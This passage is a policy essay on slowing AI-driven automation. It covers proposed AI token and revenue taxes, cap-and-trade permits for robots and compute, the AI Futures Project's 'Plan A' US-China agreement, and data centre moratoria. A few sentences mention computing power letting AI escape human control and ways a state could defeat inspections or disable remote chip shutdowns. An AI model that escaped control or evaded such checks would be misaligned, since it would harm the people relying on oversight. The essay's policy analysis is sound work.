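AI companies have mostly discussed these taxes as sources of revenue. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper suggests higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" and "taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It also proposes shifting the tax burden away from payrolls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI's accompanying web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

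In October 2025, Anthropic said taxes on computing power and tokens "deserve serious study", although they would reduce its own revenue and profits. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) lists levies on AI use as one possible source of money if unemployment rises above its historical peaks, but does not yet recommend them. It also supports rules and incentives to manage the pace of job displacement at a lower threshold, when unemployment reaches about 10%. Anthropic wants such rules to apply to all firms, because any firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others.

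Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay 10% on its tokens. The industry could easily cope with either tax. In the worked example, a 3% tax raises the price of AI from $2 to $2.06.

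On 6 August 2026, three House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which proposes a tax of about that size. Osmonbekov reports that large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. These rates would apply while unemployment was at or below 5% and rise as unemployment rose above that level. The money would pay for jobs in house building, infrastructure, child care and care for the elderly.

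The sponsors say in a press release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), that the tax would also save jobs by offsetting the tax advantages of automation. At the starting rates it could save very few. If AI prices halved every year, a 3% tax would delay the automation of each task by about two weeks. The bill taxes firms that use open-weight models, but only if they do so to reduce labour costs, which would give firms a reason to claim another purpose.

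The starting rates would also raise little compared with the cost of compensating workers. Beraja and Zorzi put that cost at $1.1 trillion for the automation of routine jobs. A 3% tax would raise that much only after AI companies had earned almost $37 trillion in revenue. The link to unemployment, which is similar to the trigger Hall suggests, would help by raising the rate when more people needed support.

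Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would take shares instead of money. Each covered company would issue enough new shares to give the US Treasury half of its equity. The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robots, although Osmonbekov names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the targets. A public fund would hold the shares and could spend 5% of its value each year on direct payments to Americans and services such as health care.

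Taking half of the existing shares would not make AI more expensive to use, but the bill would make it harder for companies to raise money by selling new shares. Whenever a company issued more shares, the Treasury would receive the same number for free. Suppose a company worth $1 billion, half owned by the Treasury, raised $100 million from new investors. The money would have to add $200 million to the company's value before the existing private owners gained anything. Companies could borrow or reinvest their profits instead, but those that depended on new shareholders would probably build fewer data centres.

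The shares would also give the government votes. A seven-member commission, appointed by the president with the Senate's approval, would use them to promote aims such as worker welfare and public safety, even at the expense of profits. It could therefore press a company to delay a new model or deploy it more gradually. But the bill forbids the commission to vote in ways that coordinate competing companies' conduct, which might prevent it from slowing the whole industry at once.

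Neither bill has come close to passing. The House sent the token tax to two committees, and FastDemocracy's tracker page for the Sanders proposal, *S 4825* (2026), lists no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June. If the bills don't pass before the present Congress ends in early January, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, according to Smith, and could pass a tax through budget reconciliation in the new Congress. But President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

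## Caps and tradable permits for computing power and robots

A tax sets the price of using a machine and leaves firms to decide how many to buy. Under cap-and-trade, the government sets the total number of machines, issues a permit for each one, and lets firms trade the permits. A firm that would gain $300,000 from another robot can buy a permit from one that would gain only $100,000. This trading determines the price of a permit and which firms get the robots.

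A cap controls the pace of automation more reliably than a tax when nobody knows how quickly machines will improve. In the previous section's example, a government that wanted to halve the pace of automation had to raise its tax to 3,100% over ten years. That schedule works only if AI prices halve every year. If they halved every eight months, automation would go twice as fast as intended. Under a cap, automation would stay at the planned pace, and the price of permits would rise instead.

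### When a cap works better than a tax

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 when a government unsure of the costs should fix the quantity and when it should fix the price. The answer depends on how steeply the harm one more machine does to other people, and the gain it brings to the firm that buys it, change as the number of machines grows.

Suppose a government has to decide how many new robots to allow in a year. If it allows *q* million, it expects the last robot to be worth 300 − 2*q* thousand dollars to its buyer, after subtracting the cost of making it, and to do 4*q* thousand dollars of harm to others. Both amounts equal $200,000 at 50 million robots. The government could therefore tax each robot $200,000 or issue 50 million permits, and expect the same result.

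Then robots turn out to be worth $60,000 more than expected, which raises the best number to 60 million. With the tax, firms buy 80 million. With the cap they still buy 50 million, and the permit price rises to $260,000. The tax allows 20 million too many, at a cost to society of $1.2 trillion, while the cap allows 10 million too few, at a cost of $300 billion. In general,

loss with the tax / loss with the cap = (*b*/*c*)²

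where *b* is how fast the harm from one more robot rises (4 in the example) and *c* is how fast the gain falls (2). If the two numbers changed places, the tax would do only a quarter as much damage as the cap.

The choice between a tax and a cap depends on the kind of harm. If each new robot displaced about as many workers as the one before, *b* would be close to zero and a tax would be better. If retraining programmes could take two million displaced workers a year but not four million, the harm would rise steeply once the programmes were full, and a cap would be better. The case for a cap is strongest if a certain amount of computing power could let AI escape human control.

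Many economists prefer a tax to a cap for carbon dioxide, because one year's emissions add little to what is already in the air and an overshoot can be corrected later. With robots that build robots, an overshoot grows, because 30 million extra machines this year mean even more next year. However, the damage from a cap that is too tight also compounds, because the missing robots would have built others.

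A government can combine a tax and a cap by selling extra permits at a ceiling price. In the example, a ceiling of $230,000 would let the number of robots rise to 65 million, which is closer to the best number than the result of either the tax or the simple cap. But the government would give up control of the quantity when demand surges, which two rival countries that had agreed to limit each other's machines could hardly accept.

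### The agreement in AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such caps is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which appeared in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do, not a forecast. Its authors put the chance that something like it will happen at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The agreement between the United States and China has five main parts:

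1. Chip makers sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send inspectors to the factories. The two governments trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. *Introducing Plan A* gives an estimate that they could find 98.5% of them, and that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the rest.

2. The chips go to data centres that the other country can inspect. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take a year or two to develop.

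3. Each country puts its data centres where the other can destroy them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them an encrypted message.

4. Both countries let AI improve at the same rate until it reaches the level of the best human experts, in the mid-2030s. They then pause, and superintelligence arrives in about 2040.

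5. AI-run industry may operate only in special economic zones, which all parties monitor, and the production of robots and computing power may at most quadruple each year.

The zones are partly a safety measure, because factories that can make new medicines quickly might also make biological weapons. They also keep the robots and chip factories within reach of the rival's weapons.

In the scenario, the American caps for 2032 are 80 million robots and computing power equal to five billion Nvidia H100 AI chips. Firms want far more than that, so a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

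Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Growth still reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and world output rises about 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

A fourfold annual limit on the growth of robots and computing power could not be expected to slow the economy more, because once machines do nearly all the work, output grows about as fast as the number of machines. A government that wanted to keep economic growth below 30% a year would have to hold the growth of robots and computing power to about 30%, rather than the 300% that a fourfold limit allows. A cap could slow an economy that much, but the AI Futures Project has chosen not to use it that way. The project wants to gain time for safety research and to stop either country from pulling far ahead.

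Accounts of the cap differ. 80,000 Hours describes it as one doubling a year instead of two. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes a supplement in which the world's stock of computing power grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (about fivefold) from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year (26% to 100%) after that. One doubling a year is the top of the later range, so the two descriptions may refer to different periods.

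### Permit revenue and the citizen's dividend

If firms renewed their permits every year, 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, which is about half of America's output in 2026, or $47,000 per resident. Most of the fees from robot and compute permits would go to American adults as a citizen's dividend, starting at $45,000 a person in 2032, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. Paying that to about 267 million adults would cost $12 trillion. Paying $1,200 to each of four billion adults in other countries, excluding China, would cost another $4.8 trillion. The total of $16.8 trillion is slightly more than the robot permits alone would raise.

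The price is believable if robots are as productive as some people expect. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* describes a $30,000 robot that pays for itself in six weeks, which means it would earn $260,000 a year. A firm could then pay $200,000 for a one-year permit and still make a profit. A permanent permit would be worth several times as much.

The later figures are harder to assess. Benzinga reports a dividend of $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040, and two of the plan's authors gave the same amounts in the interview *Buying Into the Singularity*. But *Introducing Plan A* has the dividend starting at $25,000 in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035. A rise from $45,000 to $1 million in three years is a 22-fold increase, while output growing by 85% a year would increase only about sixfold over the same period.

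Part of the explanation is that the dividend rises with computing power and not with output, because the scenario forecasts a collapse in the prices of most other goods. The tenfold increase from 2035 to 2040 is 58% a year, the middle of the supplement's range for growth in computing power. Dollar amounts so far ahead are therefore a poor guide to what people could buy. But nearly everyone would depend on this payment from the state, because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence.

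Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, objects that governments would create "state-administered scarcity rents" and then depend on them for income. He does not expect 50% growth in 2032, and he thinks the scenario moves too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that firms can legally and reliably use for almost all work. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by members of the AI Futures Project, replies that they have defended their growth forecast at length and that he does not engage with their reasons. One of them adds in the discussion that cap-and-trade is the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate, because officials set only the total.

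That answers the charge of central planning well, but not the objection about scarcity. A permit price of $200,000 means that some firm would gain about that much from one more robot, beyond the cost of making it, but has to go without. Forgoing the robot is worthwhile only if it would do at least $200,000 of harm.

A large dividend could also distort the choice of cap. In the earlier example, 50 million permits at $200,000 each raise $10 trillion. If the government issued 75 million, the price would fall to $150,000, but revenue would rise to its peak of $11.25 trillion. Voters who depend on the dividend would have a reason to demand 75 million permits, even if 50 million was the right number. If robots did so little harm that the right number was above 75 million, the same voters would have a reason to demand too few, because issuing more would reduce revenue.

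If the government gave existing firms the permits for free, as governments have often done in pollution schemes, the $16 trillion would go to the firms' owners instead of the public. The cap would still slow growth just as much.

### Whether the caps would slow anything at first

A permit is worth something only if firms want more machines than the cap allows. When the European Union began trading permits for carbon dioxide in 2005, governments issued more than companies needed, and by the end of 2007 the permits were almost worthless. Permits under a fourfold cap on robots and computing power could lose their value in the same way.

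The performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier work by the AI Futures Project, projected that the world's stock of computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* uses comparable cases to estimate that output might double every 5–8 months for four-legged robots and every 10–16 months for more mature designs.

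| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Growth factor over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots of mature design (Epoch AI) | 10–16 months | 1.7–2.3 | 8–28 |
| World AI computing power (AI 2027) | 10 months | 2.25 | 26 |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 9 months | 2.5 | 40 |
| Four-legged robots (Epoch AI) | 5–8 months | 2.8–5.3 | 64–780 |
| Fourfold cap | 6 months | 4 | 256 |

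Only the fastest estimates for four-legged robots exceed the cap. One reason is that a new factory takes 10 to 12 months to build in China (6 to 9 at best) and more than two years in most Western countries. Epoch AI also finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, powerful movement, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times current output, which implies that about 17,000 are made a year now.

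If annual output of humanoid robots quadrupled every year for six years, it would reach about 70 million. If it doubled every ten months over the same period, it would reach only 2.5 million, and an American cap of 80 million would have no effect. The scenario assumes that tens of millions of AI agents are by then helping to design and run factories, so production could grow faster than in Epoch AI's comparisons. But the whole economy would probably accelerate more slowly than robot factories. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* estimates that after full automation, energy production would take about four years to double and then about two years to double again.

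The cap might matter much more later. Davidson and Hadshar think the amount of physical labour that machines can do might eventually double in days, if very small machines could build almost anything. A fourfold limit would then be a drastic restriction. Until then, robot permits would raise no revenue to fund a dividend, even if AI had already put many people out of work.

Firms and governments give up little by accepting a cap that is too high to restrict them at first. They could set up the registers and inspections while the stakes are low. But legislators might loosen the cap as soon as it began to restrict anyone.

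### Tighter limits on AI research

A 2023 proposal would limit the growth of training compute to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 58%. At that rate, training compute could double every 18 months, half as fast as the computing power of the leading supercomputers has grown. After ten years, developers could use 100 times as much compute for training, compared with about 10,000 times if the recent trend continued. Unlike the fourfold cap, this limit would have constrained developers from the start.

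Better algorithms would offset part of the limit's effect. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given result every nine to sixteen months. With computing power also growing 58% a year, the effective size of training runs would still grow between 2.7-fold and fourfold annually. To slow that growth further, governments would have to measure how fast algorithms were improving and lower the limit to match. A training limit would also leave firms free to install as many existing AI systems and robots as they liked.

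An essay from June 2026 proposes a policy meant to cover both AI development and adoption. It combines a firm cap and a progressive tax on the computing power used for research with a separate tax on deploying more capable AI. The progressive tax's rate would rise with the amount of computing power a company uses, to discourage companies from going right up to the cap. The deployment tax would slow the spread of whatever the research produces.

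Suppose a progressive tax had these invented rates: nothing on a company's first $1 billion of research computing, 50% on the next $9 billion and 200% on anything above that. A company that spends $20 billion would owe $24.5 billion in tax. If it split into ten companies spending $2 billion each, they would owe only $5 billion in total. The tax authority would have to treat companies that share research as one, and with rates this high it could expect many disputes about which companies those are. Officials would also have to check what each chip was doing, since the same chips are used for research and for serving customers.

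IFP, an American think tank, proposes a conditional version called pacing. Governments would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. Like Kokotajlo's suggested limit on research computing, this would slow development but speed up adoption. The June design taxes both development and adoption, so it is more likely to slow the economy as well as the research.

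### Counting robots and dividing the permits

Computing power is fairly easy to count, because officials can convert different chips into a common unit such as the H100. Astral Codex Ten points out that an H100 costs about $40,000 and that hundreds of small chips wired together are a poor substitute, so phones, laptops and most other electronics would need no permit.

Robots have no such unit. The problem of defining a robot, which also affects robot taxes, is worse when each robot needs a $200,000 permit. A warehouse machine with ten arms might count as one robot or as ten. If it counted as one, firms would build machines with more arms. Fishing regulators have faced this problem for decades. When they limited the number of boats, owners bought bigger boats with stronger engines. A cap could instead limit total weight, power or lifting capacity, but firms would design their robots around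 whichever measure officials chose.

Dividing the permits between countries is probably harder still, because no obvious rule suits both the United States and China. China has about four times as many people, so dividing robot permits by population would give it about four times as many robots. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, so dividing them by current installations would favour it even more. Dividing computing power by current holdings would favour the United States. Forethought puts the shares of computing power before the agreement at 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. Under the plan, the American share falls to 35% by 2040, while China's rises to 20% and everyone else's to 45%.

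China and the United States have opposite advantages, so they might be able to strike a bargain in which China accepted fewer robots than it could build and the United States gave up part of its lead in computing. But each side would give up something it already had in return for limits on what the other might do later. Capping both countries at the same growth rate would not avoid this problem, because it would preserve the starting gap. It would also restrain China sooner, since China builds factories in about half the time the United States takes.

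Domestic politics could complicate the bargain. American workers might want a low robot cap to protect their jobs, and investors might want a high one. China's government might face less pressure to limit robots. The two countries could therefore sign the agreement on chips first and negotiate about robots a year or two later. Waiting would add little risk to safety, because there would still be few robots. Workers would have more reason to object, since a cap that begins in 2032 would not help those who lost their jobs in 2030.

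### What happens if the agreement collapses

The most serious technical objection to the plan is that computing power would build up while software is paused, an overhang that Kokotajlo himself warns of. Tom Davidson, who wrote *The Industrial Explosion* with Hadshar, compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. The world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as when the software pause began in about 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040.

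The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, multiplying computing power by *C* would make the explosion about 5^(log₁₀ *C*) times as fast.

| Year in which the agreement fails | Growth in computing power since 2030 | An explosion that would have taken a year now takes |
|---|---|---|
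| 2033 | 100-fold | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours |

Unused software would add to the problem. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, including those regulators considered too dangerous to run, so a government that broke the agreement could use all of them at once. As more countries acquired enough chips, each would also have more rivals to fear and a stronger reason to strike first.

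The plan's main protection is the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. Forethought describes three ways this could fail. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, and the explosion could be over by then. The cheater might defend its data centres or disable the remote shutdown. The other country might also decide not to attack.

Davidson worries most about the last of these, with good reason. Suppose the United States cheated in 2040, when China had just over half as much computing power. If China attacked and the United States retaliated, both would fall back on stored chips. The United States would have ten times as many, so the attack would leave China further behind. To stop the Americans from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, and would lose its own. A Chinese leader who was not convinced that AI might kill everyone would probably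 choose to race instead.

Friedman sees the opposite danger, that somebody would attack too readily. Countries can hide nuclear missiles in submarines and retaliate after a first strike, but these data centres would be valuable and deliberately exposed. In a crisis or a false alarm, each government might want to destroy the other's data centres before it lost its own. He also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests.

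Davidson proposes limiting hardware first. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, there would be no large stock of unused chips. The proposal has two drawbacks. First, hidden projects can obtain software secrets more easily than data centres, so they would benefit more from software progress. Second, larger models that reason in readable language are probably safer than small, efficient ones whose reasoning nobody can follow.

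He is unsure which approach is safer but argues for starting with the one that is easier to reverse. A government can allow more data centres later, but few governments would demolish existing ones. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, another participant favours a similar version and thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power might gain 15 to 30 years.

How bad the overhang is depends partly on whether speed is the main source of danger. Researchers would have had several more years to learn how to control AI, and a fast explosion might be safer with that knowledge than a slow one without it. Davidson himself says the overhang is a small drawback for anyone who already considers disaster almost certain. It is a large drawback for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a chip shortage to prevent an explosion in the first place.

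Limiting hardware first would slow economic growth far more. Without new chips, firms could not run many more AI workers or control many more robots, so growth would depend on using existing hardware better. A hardware limit would also leave no growing stock of permits to fund a dividend. Plan A avoids these losses by allowing most of the hardware growth that creates the overhang.

A cap on robots can create pent-up demand, because firms would rush to build as soon as the limit ended. Tradable permits have an advantage over a ban, since their price indicates how much demand has built up. If a permit for one robot sold for $200,000, ending the cap would set off a boom in robot production. A government could instead issue more permits each year until the price was close to zero, and then end the scheme with little effect. It would also have to make permits expire, or firms could save them for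 years and use them all at once.

### Who would settle disputes

The essay *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* focuses on the gap between inspecting data centres and destroying them. At one point in its scenario, in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way to build AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

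Treaties usually contain procedures to prevent quarrels like this. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, agreed to take trade disputes to panels of experts. The plan leaves disputes to bargaining power, and the only penalty it describes in detail would wreck both economies. The essay's author adds in a later comment that violations would be harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. Radar can detect a missile, but experts disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous.

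Kokotajlo may be right that even a loose agreement would be better than none, but that does not explain why either government would sign one. A president who signed would give a rival the power to cripple the country's economy, in return for protection against a danger that many politicians do not yet believe in.

This objection applies less to the caps than to the research bans. Inspectors can count chips, and a rule that lets production quadruple each year does not require a new judgement every time somebody publishes an algorithm. But the two countries would still have to decide what to do if the rule proved too loose or too tight. They could agree in advance to lower the limit by a set amount if, for example, unemployment passed 10% in either country. The Chinese and American governments would then have to trust each other's unemployment figures.

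## Restrictions on data centres, automated work and dismissals

Governments have not yet tried most of the taxes and caps described so far, but they already stop companies from building data centres, reserve some work for people and make dismissals expensive. They adopted most of these rules to protect electricity supplies, patients or jobs, not to slow the economy. The rules still give some evidence about which activities a restriction slows and which move elsewhere.

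### Pauses in Singapore, the Netherlands and Dublin

| Place | Dates | What the pause stopped | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2019 to January 2022 | New data centres | Competitions for small amounts of capacity |
| Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer | July 2019 to mid-2020 | New data centres | Designated zones and limits on total power |
| Netherlands | Nine months from February 2022 | Sites of more than 10 hectares using at least 70 megawatts | A lasting ban outside two areas in the north |
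| Dublin area | About 2021 to December 2025 | New grid connections | A duty to provide generation or storage |

Singapore's pause on new data centres held back building there. The first competition for new capacity after the pause, in 2023, awarded four winners about 80 megawatts in total, adding roughly 6% to the country's existing 1,400. Meanwhile, developers went across the strait to Johor in Malaysia, where capacity, including planned and unfinished projects, rose from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to 1,300 in 2024. The pause did not cause all of this growth, because Johor also had cheaper land and power, and demand for AI grew rapidly in those years. But the pause probably did little to reduce the region's total capacity.

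Ireland's grid operator told developers that it did not expect to connect new data centres around Dublin before 2028, although there was never a formal ban. Data centres' share of Irish electricity use still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because companies that already had contracts kept expanding. Some developers turned to the gas network and planned their own power stations. In December 2025 the regulator allowed new connections, on condition that large data centres provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

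The Dutch pauses also exempted projects that already had permission. Meta gave up a planned 166-hectare campus at Zeewolde in 2022, but political opposition to selling the company state-owned land probably mattered more than the national pause. Despite the zones and limits, Amsterdam stopped accepting new data centres again in 2025.

### American moratoria in late 2026

New York introduced the first statewide data centre moratorium in the United States on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered environmental regulators to stop processing certain permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The law firm Foley (2026) notes that the order has no fixed end date. It lasts until officials finish a study of the industry's environmental effects, which Hochul expects to take about a year. The order does not affect local permits or applications that were already complete, according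 to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid.

New York's legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium in June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). The bill covers smaller data centres and adds rules on renewable energy and labour standards. The legislature had still not sent it to Hochul in early December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

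Maine came close to acting first when its legislature voted to stop permits for data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April. Supporters were well short of the votes to override her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Her office said in *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project at a former mill in the town of Jay, where local support was strong.

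Texas matters far more to the industry. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The waiting list stood at an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than the 327 gigawatts that all the world's AI data centres might need by 2030, so a large part of the list must be speculative. Regulators expected the audit to delay 250 to 300 projects by several months (Washington Examiner, *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*). Many other projects fell outside the order (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*).

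Texas's pause on new data centre permits had begun to ease by 18 November, when state environmental regulators were reviewing permits again, according to Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause was pending an audit by the grid operator, ERCOT, which had promised to finish it by December (DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*).

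Most American moratoria on data centres are local. Researchers linked to the University of Virginia found more than 300 in force across 45 states in early November (reported in Hunter 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). Local governments passed 73 in June but only 28 in September. The most common length is one year, and councils have extended at least 25 moratoria. Many places that adopted a moratorium had no data centre proposal to stop, so the number of moratoria is a poor measure of how much building they prevented.

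Local governments also differ in their legal powers. Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted an 18-month moratorium on data centres of 25 megawatts or more, according to S&P Global (2026). Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Its attorney advised in July that Virginia law allows moratoria only in narrow circumstances, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). The county board still voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD. When Loudoun tightened its approval rules the year before, it exempted 23 data centres already in development (FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*).

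Only the proposed federal moratorium is aimed at AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, with a companion bill from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The act would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products, preventing job displacement, sharing AI companies' wealth and letting affected communities reject a data centre.

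To prevent leakage, the bill would also forbid exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. No country has such laws, so American suppliers could at first sell almost nobody the hardware for a new AI data centre. If the ban held, it would slow construction much more than any state moratorium. But chip makers could stockpile chips in the hope of repeal, and the overhang of unused chips would grow for as long as the ban lasted.

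Congress has shown little interest in a moratorium. One was not under consideration in July, when a House committee prepared data centre legislation (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). After the midterm elections, a group of House Democrats again called for the moratorium bill's passage (Times Republican, 2026, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*). Like the tax bills, it will lapse in early January unless Congress acts first. On 3 December President Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permits for infrastructure. Hunter expects it to have only some effect on data centres, because they seldom need federal permits.

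### How strong a brake delay is

The best estimate of the cost of delay comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The paper models the costs and revenues of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States, such a project is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime and takes about two years from approval to running its first chips.

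| Change | Loss to a 100-megawatt US data centre |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, mostly passed on to buyers | $172 million |

A year's delay therefore reduces the project's value more than any of the other changes, but only by 5.5%. The owner receives most of the same income a year later, so the loss is about the same as on any $10 billion investment that paid out a year late at an interest rate of just under 6%. Few developers would abandon a good project for that reason alone.

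Delaying new data centres reduces the amount of computing power more than it reduces profits. If the world's stock of computing power would otherwise grow 2.25-fold a year, as in the AI 2027 projection, delaying every new project by a year would leave it at 44% of what it would have been. But the stock would then grow as fast as before, unless governments kept lengthening the delay or limited how much companies could build.

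A delay in one state has much less effect, because developers can build in another. By the Carnegie figures, a company would lose less by giving up its tax incentives and moving than by waiting a year. Chips make up most of the cost of a data centre and usually arrive near the end of construction, so a company whose project is stuck in New York may be able to install them in Ohio instead. If chips are scarcer than buildings, a local moratorium might not reduce the country's computing power at all.

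A nationwide one-year delay would move the United States from second to fifth in the Carnegie ranking, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The ranking does not measure how many projects would leave. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe their conclusions as tentative, and their ranking does not account for the recent war between the United States and Iran, which has made the Emirates riskier. They also modelled a data centre too small to train the most advanced AI systems.

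The incentive to move would probably be stronger in an explosively growing economy. If interest rates rose to 30% along with growth, a one-year delay would reduce the present value of an investor's income by 23% instead of 5.5%. States and countries that refused to join a moratorium could then offer developers a much larger advantage than they can today.

States can also slow data centre construction by withdrawing subsidies. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) found that about 11% of the new state and federal data centre bills he reviewed would create or increase incentives, down from 32% in his previous review. The drop is in proposals for new or larger incentives, and most existing tax breaks remain in place.

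### Work that the law reserves for people

Laws that require a person to take part in a task can slow the adoption of AI without affecting its development. Their effect depends on how much of the work the person has to do.

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for notes and scheduling. At least one therapy app, Ash, stopped serving people in the state. But anyone in Illinois can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot about their problems, so the law probably did more to remove specialised products than to reduce the use of AI for emotional support.

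California's rule for health insurers is looser. Since January 2025, an insurer may use AI to review a request for treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse it as medically unnecessary. Such a rule might do little to slow a company down. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one doctor could sign 3,000 refusals an hour, compared with six if each case took ten minutes. A law that sets no minimum standard of review may therefore require a professional to sign each refusal without ensuring that they examine the case properly.

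Rules requiring a driver are harder to satisfy in name only, because somebody has to sit in the vehicle. In August 2025, New York City allowed the robotaxi company Waymo to test its cars but required a trained specialist behind the wheel. By then Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. New York's rules kept driverless taxis out of the country's largest city, but Waymo could keep improving its software elsewhere.

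California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a human driver in heavy autonomous trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Texas had no such rule, and the company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, an example of how companies' own caution can slow adoption without a legal requirement.

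A rule that requires a person to do a job can last for decades if it costs each customer little. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949, and Oregon kept a similar ban for more than seventy years before ending it in 2023. The economists Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo estimated in 2000 that the bans added 3 to 5 cents to the price of a gallon. Few voters would campaign over that amount. Reserving work for people when AI could do it for a twentieth of the price would cost far more, giving customers and firms a much stronger reason to resist.

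To hold back the whole economy, even durable rules would have to cover a lot of work, possibly more than a quarter of all tasks under the protected-task formula given earlier.

### Union contracts that limit automation

The best-known recent contract is the American dockworkers' agreement mentioned earlier, which covers ports on the East and Gulf coasts. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified the six-year agreement the following February. It bans machinery that works without any human involvement, but lets employers introduce semi-automated cranes if they protect union jobs. It also raises wages by 62% over the six years.

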